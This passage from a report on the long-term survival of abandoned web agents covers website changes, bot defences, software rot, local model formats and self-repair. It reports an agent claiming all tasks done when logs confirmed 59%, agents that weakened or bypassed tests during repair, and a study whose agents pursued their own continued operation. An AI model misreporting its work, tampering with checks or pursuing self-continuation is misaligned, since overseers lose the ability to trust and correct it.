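On version 16.11, SKILL.nb did 1.7 points worse with its old memory than without it. Across both versions, the other two systems lost between 10.6 and 14.4 points.

All three systems did better on the newer versions of GitLab than on the old one when they started without their old notes, perhaps because the newer pages were easier for the browser tool to handle. The old notes seem to have caused the losses, because they contained click identifiers and assumptions about page layout that no longer applied.

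SKILL.nb avoids this by storing a plain-language instruction for each step, along with any code and checks to run before and after. If the code fails its check, the system follows the instruction instead. An agent with a simpler memory could get some of the same protection by retrying the task without its notes after a few failures.

Saved procedures were unreliable even without a redesign. When El Hattami and colleagues repeated successful tasks three times with different wording and starting pages, SKILL.nb kept 92% of its successes, ReasoningBank 76% and Agent Workflow Memory 72%. So some failures that follow a redesign would have happened anyway.

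*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) compared three kinds of website change. Four systems learned procedures on one version of GitLab, Magento (software for online shops) or WordPress (software for building websites). They then attempted 355 tasks on that version and on a version with a different design. In further runs, the researchers altered the page's layout and code without removing any function, or added windows that covered the page and blocked clicks. The table gives the average success rate of the four systems.

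| Version of the website | No further change | Altered page structure | Interrupting windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one used for learning | 46% | 41% | 22% |
| The different one | 36% | 29% | 15% |

Across both versions, the success rate was 41% without further changes, 35% with altered page structure, and 19% with interruptions. Cookie notices and newsletter invitations similarly interrupt visitors to real websites. If an agent learned a procedure without them, the procedure has no step for closing them. A club could therefore cause more failures by adding a pop-up to its old form than by redesigning the form.

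The different version may also have been harder, so out-of-date procedures may not explain the whole drop from 46% to 36%. Chen and colleagues recovered part of the losses by making one system check which actions the current page allowed. This raised its success rate with interruptions from 27% to 33% on the familiar version and from 18% to 20% on the different one.

Averaged over all conditions, the four systems completed 53% of the WordPress tasks and 18% of the GitLab tasks. This is mildly encouraging for the river task, because small clubs are more likely to use WordPress than software as complicated as GitLab.

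Redesigning even one control on a website may affect whether an agent succeeds. For *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six imitation Russian websites on which they can replace a single control, for example a pop-up calendar with a box for typing the date. The published scores combine the original and altered tasks, so they don't show how much such changes affect performance. They do show that agents can be wrong about their own success. One agent reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the websites' logs confirmed only 59%.

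A new date box could cause this kind of error in the river task. If the box expects the month first, an agent that types 4 October as 04/10 enters 10 April. The form may accept the date, and if it does, the agent will report success.

### What the redesign experiments leave out

The redesigns in these experiments never made a task impossible, because Chen and colleagues required the goal, the necessary functions and the test for success to stay the same in every version. But a real club might remove its form, add a compulsory question whose answer the agent doesn't know, or restrict the form to paid-up members.

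The experiments also used private copies of websites, whose operators had no reason to block the agents. Emelyanov and colleagues list anti-bot defences among the difficulties of testing on live sites. *WAREX* (2025) offers a way to add delays, script errors and pop-ups to existing tests, and argues that most robustness tests neglect recovery from such everyday failures. None of the experiments followed an agent on live websites for months.

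Most of the models tested were small or are now outdated. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The best models of late 2026 would probably lose less after a redesign, but these results can't show how much less.

### Browser and driver versions

A version mismatch between Chrome and ChromeDriver stops an agent from using any website. If Chrome updates itself but ChromeDriver does not, the agent will probably fail within about two weeks under Chrome's two-week release schedule. Under the earlier schedule, it would have had about four weeks.

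Playwright, another library for controlling browsers, in effect pins the browser by installing a build that matches each release of the library. But after a year, the pinned browser is about 26 Chrome versions behind.

Most websites still work in a year-old browser, but over several years more of them will use features that it lacks. A form may then appear on the screen but not respond when the agent clicks. Some bot defences also treat a very old browser as a warning sign, because few people still use one. Automatic updates to the browser and its driver are therefore better for an agent that has to last, even though any update could break something.

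### How websites refuse automated visitors

Website owners use bot defences to stop spam, password guessing and mass copying. These defences can also block a harmless agent, because they often classify visitors by their behaviour and connection rather than their purpose.

A rate limit is the maximum number of requests a visitor may make in a given time. If a visitor exceeds it, the server returns a "too many requests" error, sometimes with a time to wait. An agent that makes one short visit each morning should stay well below most limits, but it may exceed them if its scaffold retries immediately after every error.

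A challenge is a test that a site runs before it shows a page. It may check the browser in the background or require the visitor to tick a box or solve a puzzle. Until the agent passes, it sees the challenge instead of the club's form.

Login checks can begin without any change to the website. A site may ask for a code from the operator's phone because the agent's internet address has changed. Many sites also lock an account after several wrong passwords, so if a club makes its members choose new passwords, an agent that keeps trying the old one may lock itself out.

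Agent A is also at risk because its server shares a range of internet addresses with the hosting company's other customers. If one of them sends spam, a website may block the whole range.

A security company can change its defences for many websites at once. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new domains on 1 July 2025. Existing customers could turn on a similar block. The default was meant for crawlers that collect pages for AI companies, so it wouldn't necessarily affect an agent that fills in one form a day. But if both clubs used the same security company and it introduced a stricter default for agents, both websites might refuse the example agents on the same day, even if neither club had changed its site.

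Two of the surveys of missing pages give rough rates of blocking, 4% of addresses for British research software and about 6% of computer scientists' homepages. If each of the river task's three websites had an independent 5% chance of refusing an agent, the chance of at least one refusal would be 14%.

That calculation is of little use for an agent that already works, because its operator would have noticed a refusal during set-up. The agent's working life depends on how often websites that once accepted it start to refuse it, which the surveys didn't measure. The survey data also came from crawlers that opened public pages, mostly academic ones, while the example agents log in with an ordinary browser.

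### Signed identities for approved agents

Some companies now let websites check which agent is visiting. Under a scheme called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching private key. A website or its security company checks the signature and decides whether to admit the agent. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare recognises a group of signed agents.

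A valid signature proves who is responsible for an agent, but the website can still refuse the agent. The scheme could help legitimate agents that websites now confuse with harmful bots. However, unsigned agents could have more trouble getting access if websites begin to accept only agents on an approved list. Neither example agent has a signed identity, and after the operator leaves, nobody is there to apply for one.

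A signed agent also has more dependencies. Its public key has to stay online, so if the operator published the key on a personal domain, the agent's signatures become useless when the domain lapses. Signatures include an expiry time, so the machine's clock must be right. An agent that uses a company's signed browser service doesn't have to manage its own key, but it depends on the company keeping the service running.

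### Why a better model doesn't restore access

After a redesign, the club still wants its members' readings, and the new page contains the information an agent needs to submit them, so a better model is more likely to find the right box. If the website refuses the agent, it sends an error or a challenge instead of the form, and even a model that understands that page perfectly has nowhere to enter the readings.

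A website's owner may still object to an agent that logs in with its operator's password. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its browser agent, which could shop on Amazon through customers' own accounts. Amazon objected to this access even though the customers had asked the agent to shop for them.

The club that owns the website has to restore access, for example by changing a setting, approving the agent or offering an API. An agent with an email account could ask for this, but the club may first want to know who is responsible for the agent, and that person no longer answers messages. Unless the club agrees anyway, the agent should stop visiting that site and keep sending readings to the other club.

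## Whether old software and old local models still run

An installed program can run for years if nothing on its machine changes. The two main threats are an automatic update that replaces a library the program uses, and having to reinstall the program after some of its old libraries have disappeared.

An agent can face either threat, or neither. Agent B's scaffold and model stay the same on disk until something replaces them, but the browser they control updates itself. Some cloud platforms reinstall an agent by building a fresh copy after every restart. Most of the research on old software concerns reinstallation, so its results apply directly only to agents on those platforms.

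### Pinning, lock files and containers

A scaffold that uses Selenium also needs the libraries that Selenium depends on, and the libraries that those depend on. If the operator pins only Selenium's version, two installations a year apart can have different versions of the other libraries. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version of every library.

The lock file doesn't contain the libraries, so they must still be available from a server. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) describes an attempt to run 19 notebooks (documents that combine code with text and results). One failed because the exact module version it required was no longer available for download.

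A container is an isolated environment that has its own files and shares only the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the rest of the machine. An image is a stored copy of those files. Developers usually create it from a recipe called a Dockerfile, which might start from a standard Python image, install some libraries and copy in the program. Each build from the recipe downloads the libraries again and may get different versions.

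| Method | What it keeps the same | What can still change or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning one library | That library's version | The libraries it needs, the programming language, the operating system |
| Lock file | The versions of all the program's libraries | The downloads themselves, and often the language and system libraries |
| Dockerfile | The steps of the installation | Whatever those steps download |
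| Container image | Every file above the kernel | The kernel, graphics driver, hardware and websites |

Images can also disappear from the online registries that store them. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) looked for 3,620 images that projects had published in 2023. Less than two years later, 57% were no longer accessible. An agent with the image on its own disk would be unaffected, but one whose cloud platform downloads the image whenever it moves to a new machine would fail at the next move. An image also keeps the list of root certificates it was built with, so a container that still starts may eventually be unable to open secure websites.

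### How fast old programs become impossible to rebuild

The best evidence comes from programs that researchers know could once be built. In September 2014, Tufano, Palomba and colleagues collected the saved versions of 100 Java projects for *There and Back Again* and tried to compile each one (turn its source code into a program that can run). On average, only 38% of a project's versions compiled. Failures to find or download libraries caused 58% of the errors, and problems compiling the code itself caused 4%.

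A single library can cause a long run of failures. In Apache Oozie, a library that the build tool couldn't find broke 408 versions in a row. Another project used only two outside libraries, and all 1,759 of its versions compiled.

Older versions compiled less often. In the median project, 12% of the earliest quarter of versions compiled, compared with 47% of the latest quarter. The averages were much closer, at 36% and 44%, so the effect of age is smaller than the medians suggest.

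Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and colleagues (*Revisiting the building of past snapshots*, 2022) repeated the experiment in 2020 with 79 of the projects. The share of all versions that compiled had fallen from 22.3% to 14.4%. These figures are lower than the 38% because projects with long histories count for more. Of the 22,737 versions that had compiled in 2014, 63.7% still did. If the losses were steady, about 8% of the remaining versions stopped compiling each year.

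Missing or unreachable libraries accounted for 59% of the new failures, and none came from compiling the code. This fits Parnas's view that an unchanged program stays correct while its surroundings change. But one missing library can break hundreds of versions, so 8% a year is a rough estimate.

Containers built from recipes seem to decay faster. Malka and colleagues took 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded between July and October 2023 and tried them again less than two years later. 72% still worked, a loss of at least 15% a year. The researchers used different machines, which may explain some of the failures. Of 121 recipes for Docker's official images, which have a reputation for quality, 88% still worked.

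Rebuilding an image often changes the versions of the software in it. Malka and colleagues compared the packages in 1,096 rebuilt images with those in the originals. In half of the images, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version, and only 70 images kept the same version of every package. An agent could therefore restart after a rebuild but behave differently. Following common advice, such as pinning versions, made little difference to whether a build worked.

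Solarin (2026) found a lower success rate in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, where only 56% of 2,000 GitHub projects with a Dockerfile produced an image. Unlike the builds from 2023, these Dockerfiles had no record of earlier success, so some may never have worked on another person's machine.

Tools such as Nix and Guix go further than a lock file and describe the whole environment in which a program is built. In *Reproducibility of Build Environments through Space and Time* (2024), Malka and colleagues cite recent experiments that support this approach. But rebuilding old software this way may still depend on downloads. They point out that rebuilding individual packages from a 2017 collection doesn't show that anyone could rebuild the whole collection without the project's stored copies.

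### Research scripts that fail on another computer

Studies of scientists' code report even lower success rates, but much of that code was never easy to run elsewhere. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2021) tested scripts in the statistical language R that researchers had published on Harvard's Dataverse between 2010 and 2020. They tried each script under three versions of R and counted it as a success if it ran under any of them. Without changes, 25% ran. Automatic corrections, such as removing references to folders on the author's computer and installing missing libraries, raised this to 40%. Both figures exclude scripts that ran out of time, which were about half of the total.

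Old R scripts didn't clearly do better with an old version of the language. Trisovic and colleagues suggest this is because R installs the newest libraries by default, which may not work with an old script or an old version of R. Pinning only the language version is therefore weak protection for an agent.

A newer test had a similar result. *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF* (Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues, 2025) examined social scientists' projects on a research-sharing website. Only three of 264 projects had a standard file listing their libraries, so the researchers used a program to work out what each script needed and built a container for it. Of 460 scripts, 26% ran without an error.

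Missing packages caused 26% of the failures, and failed installations caused another 8%. But 27% came from invalid paths or files that the script couldn't read. Many of those scripts would have failed on a second computer on the day of publication, so software rot can't explain their failures.

Notebooks from biomedical papers did even worse. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) tried to rerun 15,817 notebooks that listed their libraries. They could install all the listed libraries for 10,388, but only 1,203 of those ran to the end, and 27% of the ones that did gave different results from the original. Some differences may be harmless, such as those caused by random numbers, but others could be errors that gave no warning.

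Some notebooks that failed earlier run once their environment is rebuilt more carefully. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) reports that a notebook from the project mofax, whose libraries had failed to install in an earlier test, ran in a new container. A notebook from PhysiCOOL also got past installation but then stopped because a module was missing.

### What the rebuild rates mean for an installed agent

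When an operator abandons a working agent, its libraries are already installed and its folders exist, so it avoids the problems that stop most research scripts from running. The missing downloads in the Java experiment would not have stopped a compiled copy that was already running.

Installation also seems to be the hardest step for old code in general. *Testing the past* (Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and Gortázar, 2024) found that building from source was the main obstacle to running tests in old Java projects. In some projects, the tests passed in a very large share of past versions.

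A comparison using the Docker results shows that the danger therefore depends on how often the agent has to be rebuilt. If a platform rebuilds an agent from its recipe every week, the agent fails soon after any necessary download disappears. At a loss of 15% a year, half of these agents would stop within a little over four years. At the same rate, an agent that the platform rebuilds only once, after two years, has about a 28% chance of failure, while an agent that nobody rebuilds doesn't face this risk.

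Agent B has no platform to reinstall it, so if its disk fails, the agent ends even if every library is still available.

### Automatic updates

Updates differ in how much they change. Debian and Ubuntu normally fix security flaws in the library version already installed, which rarely breaks other programs. Chrome installs a newer version of itself, which adds features and sometimes removes old ones. Upgrading to a new operating system release replaces many libraries at once, but Ubuntu doesn't normally do this without someone's consent.

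Security updates also end. Ubuntu 24.04 gets standard ones for five years, until 2029. After that, the machine's libraries stay as they are unless someone upgrades it or arranges longer support. The browser may keep updating for a while, but new versions eventually require a newer operating system. Chrome 109, released in January 2023, was the last version for Windows 7.

An automatic update can make a graphics card unusable even if each new file is correct. A graphics driver has one part inside the kernel and other parts that programs load from the disk. If an update replaces the files on the disk while the old driver is still running in the kernel, newly started programs can fail to use the card because the versions don't match. Restarting the computer normally fixes this, so a short power cut could fix the problem for Agent B if the computer turns itself back on.

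An operator preparing to leave should probably let some of the machine's software update and freeze other parts. The browser, root certificates and DNS software need updates because they have to work with outside systems that change. The model and the programs that run it communicate only with each other and the scaffold, so they can be frozen. Freezing them avoids new incompatibilities, but it also means they get no security fixes.

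### The software under Agent B's model

When the scaffold sends a prompt, an inference program loads the model's parameters and calculates the reply. On an Nvidia card, the program does most of the arithmetic through Nvidia's CUDA library. The driver passes this work to the card, and the operating system gives these programs access to memory and files.

| Layer | What might replace it | What could go wrong |
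|---|---|---|
| Weight file, which holds the model's parameters | Normally nothing | The disk damages it |
| Inference program | A manual update, or an automatic one in some desktop applications | The new program can't read the old weight file |
| Graphics library | An update to the inference program or the system | The library is too new for the driver |
| Graphics driver | A system update | The new driver no longer supports the card |
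| Operating system | Automatic updates until support ends | A new kernel doesn't work with the old driver |

Nvidia designs new drivers to run programs built for older versions of CUDA, so an old inference program usually still works after a driver update. Updating the program but not the driver is riskier, because the new program may need a newer CUDA version than the driver supports.

If the operator freezes the driver, the kernel should usually stay frozen too. On Linux, part of the driver has to match the kernel, and an old driver may not install under a much newer kernel. Without a working driver, the agent can't use the card and has to fall back on the main processor.

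### When llama.cpp stopped reading its old model files

The clearest case of a local model failing after an update comes from llama.cpp, a free inference program that many other applications build on. In August 2023, its developers switched from its original family of file formats, GGML, to GGUF, which can store labelled information about a model alongside its parameters.

The update made every existing GGML model incompatible, as ggerganov (2023) warned in the proposal, *GGUF*. Users had to get the original model data and convert it again. The developers merged the change on 21 August, less than four weeks after the proposal.

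An inference program recognises a file's format by a few characters at the start, called a magic number. In *invalid magic number*, a discussion on the model-sharing website Hugging Face, a user tried to open a GGML copy of Llama 2 with the latest llama.cpp. The program immediately stopped with the message "invalid magic number 67676a74". That number encodes the letters "ggjt", which marked the old format, but the new program required "GGUF".

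Returning to an earlier version of llama.cpp made the file work again. The model's parameters were intact, and the earlier version could still read them. If Agent B had used that file and that version in 2023, the switch to GGUF wouldn't have affected it until somebody updated llama.cpp.

Updating could also break applications built on llama.cpp. GPT4All, a desktop program for running local models, read only GGUF files from version 2.5.0 onwards, according to cebtenzzre's note in *README*. Models that people had used with earlier versions stopped working after the update. KoboldCpp's developers instead tried to keep old formats working, according to kweel's personal notes, *llama.cpp breaking change*. kweel adds that nobody can force a person with a working local model to update.

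Old model files could also be converted. In September 2023, KerfuffleV2 (2023), in *convert-llama-ggmlv3-to-gguf*, extended a conversion script to handle files even older than the last GGML format. A maintained agent could have been running again within minutes, but an abandoned one would have had to recognise the error, find the script and run it, all without the model it normally used to think.

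GGUF was designed to make such breaks less common by letting developers add new labels without making existing files unreadable. But it had its own break in November 2023, when *gguf : print error for GGUFv1 files* (ggerganov, 2023) made llama.cpp print an error for files in GGUF's first version, which was less than three months old.

Later changes to llama.cpp affected the programs that connect to it more than the model files. On 31 January 2024, according to llama.cpp's *Commit Graph*, its developers removed two items from the interface that other programs use. They first wrote a deprecation notice, then changed it to announce the removal. In June 2024 they renamed the main commands; "server", for example, became "llama-server". A startup script that used the old name would have failed after a fresh installation, even if the model file still worked.

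These examples come from a young, fast-changing project, so they can't give a failure rate for local models. They do show that the danger came from updating the inference program, which Agent B never has to do.

### Updates that make a local model worse

A new inference program can load an old model but still give it prompts in the wrong format. A chat model is trained on conversations in a particular layout, with special markers that show where each message begins and ends. The rules for this layout are called a prompt template. GGUF files can include one, but whether it is used depends on the inference program or the scaffold.

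If an update applies a different template, the model still receives all the words but may not distinguish the instructions from the rest. It might fail to use a tool, or write the user's next message itself. The scaffold would receive the output as an ordinary reply, perhaps without a valid tool call. An operator can reduce this risk by storing the template with the agent and keeping the inference program fixed.

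The way a program divides text into tokens can also change. In spring 2024, llama.cpp's developers corrected this step for several models, including Llama 3. Some older GGUF files lacked information the corrected program needed. They still loaded, but with a warning that answers would be worse and advice to regenerate the file. On an abandoned machine, that warning would only have gone into a log.

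### Old graphics cards and single-file packages

Manufacturers eventually drop old graphics cards from new drivers. Nvidia's 580 series is the last to support the GeForce GTX 10 cards, which first went on sale in 2016. When the Linux distribution Arch moved to the 590 series in December 2025, it warned that the new driver wouldn't load on those cards. Their owners had to install an older driver from a separate package.

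The old cards could still do the same calculations, but a machine that installed the new driver could not use its card until someone intervened. Machines that kept the 580 driver and a compatible kernel continued to work. Many other distributions package each driver series separately, so an automatic update is less likely to move a machine to a new series.

An operator can remove some of the layers by using llamafile, a Mozilla project that packs an inference program and a model's weights into one file. The file can run on several operating systems without a separate installation. Keeping the program and weights together prevents the mismatch that followed the switch to GGUF.

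Llamafile still relies on the operating system and, if it uses a graphics card, on its driver. Windows can't run program files larger than 4 gigabytes, so bigger models need a separate weight file on Windows. The package contains only the model and its inference program, so Agent B's browser, scaffold and passwords would remain separate.

### The cost of standing still

An old inference program keeps its security flaws. Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, drew attention to flaws in the code that reads model files, which an attacker could exploit with a specially made file. The developers fixed them in January 2024, and Willison urged anyone with an installation more than a month old to upgrade. Agent B opens the same trusted file every morning, so it would be fairly safe from these flaws without the update. A flaw in how the program handles prompts would be more serious,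 because the agent feeds text from websites into its prompts.

The model's knowledge also becomes outdated, even if every program still works. If Agent B's model learned from text up to early 2026 and the agent is still running in 2036, the model's parameters contain nothing about the ten years in between. A hosted model also stops learning when its provider fixes a snapshot, but the provider usually retires that snapshot within about two years, which limits how outdated it can become while the agent is using it.

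This hardly matters for copying a river level. The number is on the page, and the scaffold can supply the date from the computer's clock. (The scaffold should do this, because a model may otherwise assume that the current year is close to the end of its training data.)

Other tasks depend more on knowledge that goes out of date. An agent that sorts mail might flag messages from a genuine bank as suspicious because the bank opened after its training ended, or miss a new kind of fraud. One that prepares invoices might use an old tax rate from memory. Searching the web can correct these mistakes, but only if the model detects that it needs to search. The operator could make the scaffold look up the tax rate every time, so the decision to search doesn't depend on the model.

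An old model's older training data may be an advantage when it repairs its own machine. If nobody has updated the libraries since the operator left, they still accept the commands the model learned in training, whereas a newer model might suggest commands that those versions don't have.

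## Whether agents can maintain themselves

An agent that could repair its own faults might survive most of the failures described so far. It would have to notice a fault, find the cause, change its code or settings, test the change, and have the permissions and money to put it into use. In the hardest recent test of library updates, the best agent completed about half of the tasks. But the researchers told that agent what to work on, which nobody does for an abandoned agent.

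### Noticing a fault

A scaffold can easily detect a crash or an error message, but faults that produce no error are harder to find, even for companies with engineers on duty. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a project's existing tests can miss faults introduced by a library update. It cites Spotify, which reported in September 2026 that an automatic library update had passed its safety checks and then failed in use.

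An abandoned agent has only the checks its operator wrote and its model's judgement, and that judgement is a weak safeguard. On the imitation Russian websites, for example, one agent reported finishing every task, but according to the websites' logs it had finished only 59%. Checking the actual result is more reliable. If the angling clubs display the readings they receive, the scaffold could open each club's public page after submitting the form and check that today's figure appears. This would catch a form that rejected the entry without showing an error, but not a figure that the agent had copied correctly from the wrong measuring station.

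### Finding the cause

If a library update removes a function, the error message usually includes the function's name. The cause is harder to find if the function keeps its name but behaves differently. In *Who Broke Me?*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2026) collected 100 such cases from real Python and JavaScript projects. In one, a chat program that runs polls about coffee shops used a function from the lodash library to pick three random venues. After an update, the function returned only one. The program then stored an empty list and failed six tests, but lodash did not appear in any of the failed checks.

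The researchers gave each broken project and its error message to an agent that could use only the command line. They ran the agent three times on each case with each of two open-weight models. On average, qwen3-coder repaired 49.7% of the cases and GLM-4.5-Air repaired 60.0%. In about two-thirds of the failures, the agent never identified the function that had changed. Most runs (61% with qwen3-coder and 83% with GLM-4.5-Air) relied on the error message and trial and error, without looking at the updated library's documentation or code.

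Reading every change isn't practical either, because the differences between the two library versions had a median length of 115,866 lines. Chen and colleagues therefore ran each failing test with both versions and recorded what every call to the library returned. They looked for calls with different results, picked the most likely cause, and gave the agent only the related changes. This raised the success rates to 58.0% and 67.3%.

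An operator could make the same comparison possible by leaving a working copy of the old libraries on the machine. The agent could then go back to the old version and might not need to change its code. The experiment didn't allow this, so its scores probably understate how well an agent could recover from its own automatic updates. Going back doesn't help if a website or web service requires the newer version.

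Both models came out in 2025 and are probably too large to run on an ordinary home graphics card. A smaller model on Agent B's computer might do worse, although small models have also improved since then.

### Changing the code

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called DepBench from 203 real library updates on GitHub, in five programming languages. In each, an automatic service had proposed a newer version of a library, and a person had to change the project's code to work with it. The researchers gave agents the old project and an hour to update the library, then ran hidden tests on the result. The table shows the share of tasks that each model completed with each of four coding tools (scaffolds). A dash means that the model and the tool couldn't work together.

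| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.5% | 48.8% | 49.3% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 41.4% | – | 43.3% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.1% | – | 28.1% | 26.1% |

The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5.5 completed 100 tasks with Copilot CLI but only 70 with Claude Code. A scaffold designed for filling in forms, like Agent A's, would probably do worse than either. Models released since the study would probably score higher.

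The most common problem was an incomplete change, which appeared in 36% of the failed attempts. In one task, a library for connecting to GitLab began storing ID numbers in a larger format. Two agents updated the code that connects to GitLab but left another function converting the numbers back to the old format. In 31% of the failures, the changed program ran but behaved wrongly, and in 29% the agent had misjudged the cause. Some failures had more than one problem. The percentages are rough because AI models assigned the labels, and agreement between their labels was only moderate.

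*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on a different test, also called DepBench. Codex completed 87.4% of the test's 95 updates and Claude Code 81.1%. The researchers' method, which sends GPT-5.5 condensed instructions in a single request, completed 89.5%.

The choice of updates probably explains most of the gap. Yang and colleagues used ten popular libraries with well-documented changes, such as the move from version 4 to version 5 of JUnit, a Java testing library. The models' training data probably included many examples of these changes. An abandoned agent will also use some popular libraries, but as its model ages, more of the changes will have happened after its training ended. The lower scores are therefore a better guide to how it would do after several years.

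Documentation can make up for some of this missing knowledge, but only in a usable form. When Yang and colleagues gave agents the libraries' raw release notes, success rates fell by up to 23 percentage points. Short rules distilled from the same notes raised success rates. Luo and colleagues had some success with general instructions to read the migration guide, update all the affected code and test the result. These instructions raised the number of tasks completed from 100 to about 115 for Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, and from 99 to about 105 for Codex. An operator could leave similar instructions in the scaffold.

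A program that nobody has updated for years may need many repairs at once. *RepoRescue* (2026) tests whether agents can make old projects work in a modern environment without changing what the projects do. The test includes 193 Python and 122 Java projects. Of the Python projects, 47 are libraries that other programs still need although nobody maintains them. People made 2,851 copies of these libraries on GitHub after maintenance stopped, and some of the copies may contain the necessary repairs. An abandoned agent wouldn't receive those repairs automatically, because its list of libraries still points to the originals.

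### Outdated suggestions and AI co-authors

Models often suggest deprecated library functions. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `torch.svd()`, which PyTorch's developers have replaced with `torch.linalg.svd()` and plan to remove. The paper cites an earlier study in which 37.4% of the library functions that GPT-3.5 suggested were deprecated.

That figure is too old to describe current models. Lin and colleagues also tested three small models from 2024. For each model, they found more than 900 prompts that it answered with a deprecated function in all three attempts. They chose these prompts because the models failed on them, so the result doesn't show how often such failures happen.

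This problem affects any model that stays the same while libraries change. Outdated suggestions cause no failures on a machine with frozen libraries, but more of them will fail each year if the libraries update automatically. Lin and colleagues corrected many of the suggestions by adjusting the models' parameters, but they had to know the right replacements. An operator can't make such corrections in advance for functions that developers will withdraw after the operator has left.

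People already use AI to write many of the repairs that follow a model's retirement. In Kim's data, 43% of the commits matched to a retirement credit an AI coding assistant as co-author. Kim reports the figure "without interpretation". AI helped write these changes, but a person may still have noticed the fault, requested the repair and approved it.

Most of the migrations came late, although many were small enough for a current model to write easily. Much of the delay was therefore probably because people hadn't noticed the retirement or hadn't got round to migrating.

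### Testing a repair

An abandoned agent can retry a failed repair, but retrying helps less than one would expect from the average scores. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, qwen3-coder repaired 49.7% of cases on average. If its three attempts at each case had been independent, at least one would have succeeded in 1 − 0.503³, or 87%, of cases. The actual figure was 68%. For GLM-4.5-Air, it was 75%, compared with 94% if attempts had been independent. The figures were lower because each model tended to fail on the same cases every time.

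Trying a different model or scaffold may help more. The best combination of model and scaffold that Luo and colleagues tested completed 100 of the 203 tasks, but 138 tasks were completed by at least one of the ten combinations. An agent can benefit from extra attempts only if it can reliably tell which one worked, which the researchers did with hidden tests.

Agents can also weaken or bypass the tests. Luo and colleagues found signs of this in 71 of 1,262 failed attempts, so operators should store the tests where the agent can't edit them. Few developers seem to prepare such tests for a change of model. Only 4.5% of the commit messages in Kim's data mention an evaluation or a set of regression tests, which check that old functions still work.

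Both example agents could test part of a repair on saved copies of the river page and the clubs' forms, but they can test the final submission only on the live websites, where an invented reading would become a false record. The safest test is to submit the real reading once each morning and check whether it appears.

### Permissions and the cost of a repair

The computing needed for a repair can cost very little. Chen and colleagues paid about 10 cents per successful repair with qwen3-coder and 6 cents with GLM-4.5-Air, including the cost of failed attempts. Agent A's automatic payments could easily cover that. A stronger model would cost more, but an agent that needs only a few repairs a year could probably still afford it.

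Permissions are a harder problem. An agent can't repair its scaffold unless the operator lets it edit the scaffold's files, and fixing a graphics driver requires administrator rights. These permissions also make mistakes more dangerous, because an agent that breaks its own scaffold may be unable to restart. The operator can limit the damage with a small separate program that keeps the last working version and restores it if the agent fails after a change. This program has to be ordinary code so that it can run even if the model has stopped working.

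### When the agent needs the broken part to make the repair

A model can't work on a fault that prevents it from running or receiving requests. The table shows which faults each example agent's model could still work on, assuming the operator has given the agent the necessary tools and permissions but no second model.

| Fault | Agent A's model | Agent B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A club changes its form | Can work on it | Can work on it |
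| Chrome and its driver don't match | Can work on it | Can work on it |
| The scaffold doesn't start | Can't be reached | Can't be reached |
| The internet connection fails | Can't be reached | Can work on it, but can't look anything up |
| The provider retires the model | Can't be reached | Doesn't apply |
| The model's API key expires | Can't be reached | Doesn't apply |
| The graphics driver fails | Doesn't apply | Can work on it only if the main processor can run the model |

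To keep itself running, Agent A would have to switch to a new model before its provider retires the old one. While the old model is still available, it could read about its replacement, change the settings and test them. After the retirement, the scaffold still runs and receives an error message, but no model is left to interpret it.

Suppose Agent A uses an OpenAI model with a published shutdown date. It could prepare as follows:

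1. Every morning, ordinary code in the scaffold checks the model's entry in OpenAI's list for a shutdown date.
2. When a date appears, the scaffold gives the old model a new task, which is to choose a replacement from the list. The old model shouldn't rely on its memory for this, because its training ended before the newer models came out.
3. The scaffold sends the new model a saved river page. If the new model rejects the request, for example because it includes a temperature setting, the old model reads the error and the documentation and corrects the request.
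4. For the next few weeks, both models read the real page each morning, but only the old one submits the forms.
5. If their answers agree, the scaffold switches to the new model. It keeps the old settings until the shutdown date in case it has to switch back.

The new model then has to do the same before its own retirement. If Agent A used a Claude model, it would have to look for the retirement date on Anthropic's deprecation page. With 60 days' notice, a weekly check would leave it at least 53 days to prepare.

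Kim suggests that providers put deprecation warnings in API replies, because several developers learned of a retirement only from a "not found" error. These warnings would help an abandoned agent even more, since its scaffold processes every reply, while notices emailed to its operator go unread.

If Agent A misses the deadline, a second model can make the repair, provided the operator set up access beforehand, preferably with another provider. Of the commits in Kim's data that name a new model, only 16% added a second provider alongside the first. A fixed rule that switches models after a "not found" error is simpler, but it can't adapt a request that the new model rejects.

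Agent B has no such deadline. It could download a newer open-weight model while the old one still works, and keep the old file in case the new model fails. But a newer model may need more memory than the graphics card has, or it may need a newer inference program, which could cause new faults. Agent B might therefore last longer if it kept its old model until that model could no longer do the task.

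Agent B's weak point is its inference program, which the model can't repair after a bad update. The separate program that restores the last working version of the scaffold should therefore also keep a copy of the inference program.

### Twelve weeks with six agents

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the longest recent run whose upkeep researchers have described. The researchers kept a group of agents running on the open internet for about twelve weeks, from late March to mid-June 2026, starting with one agent and adding five more. Five of the six used hosted models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and one used an open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, on a local machine. The agents had no assigned task, but the researchers designed them to treat their own continued operation as a goal. They wrote essays, composed music, ran websites and tried to earn money.

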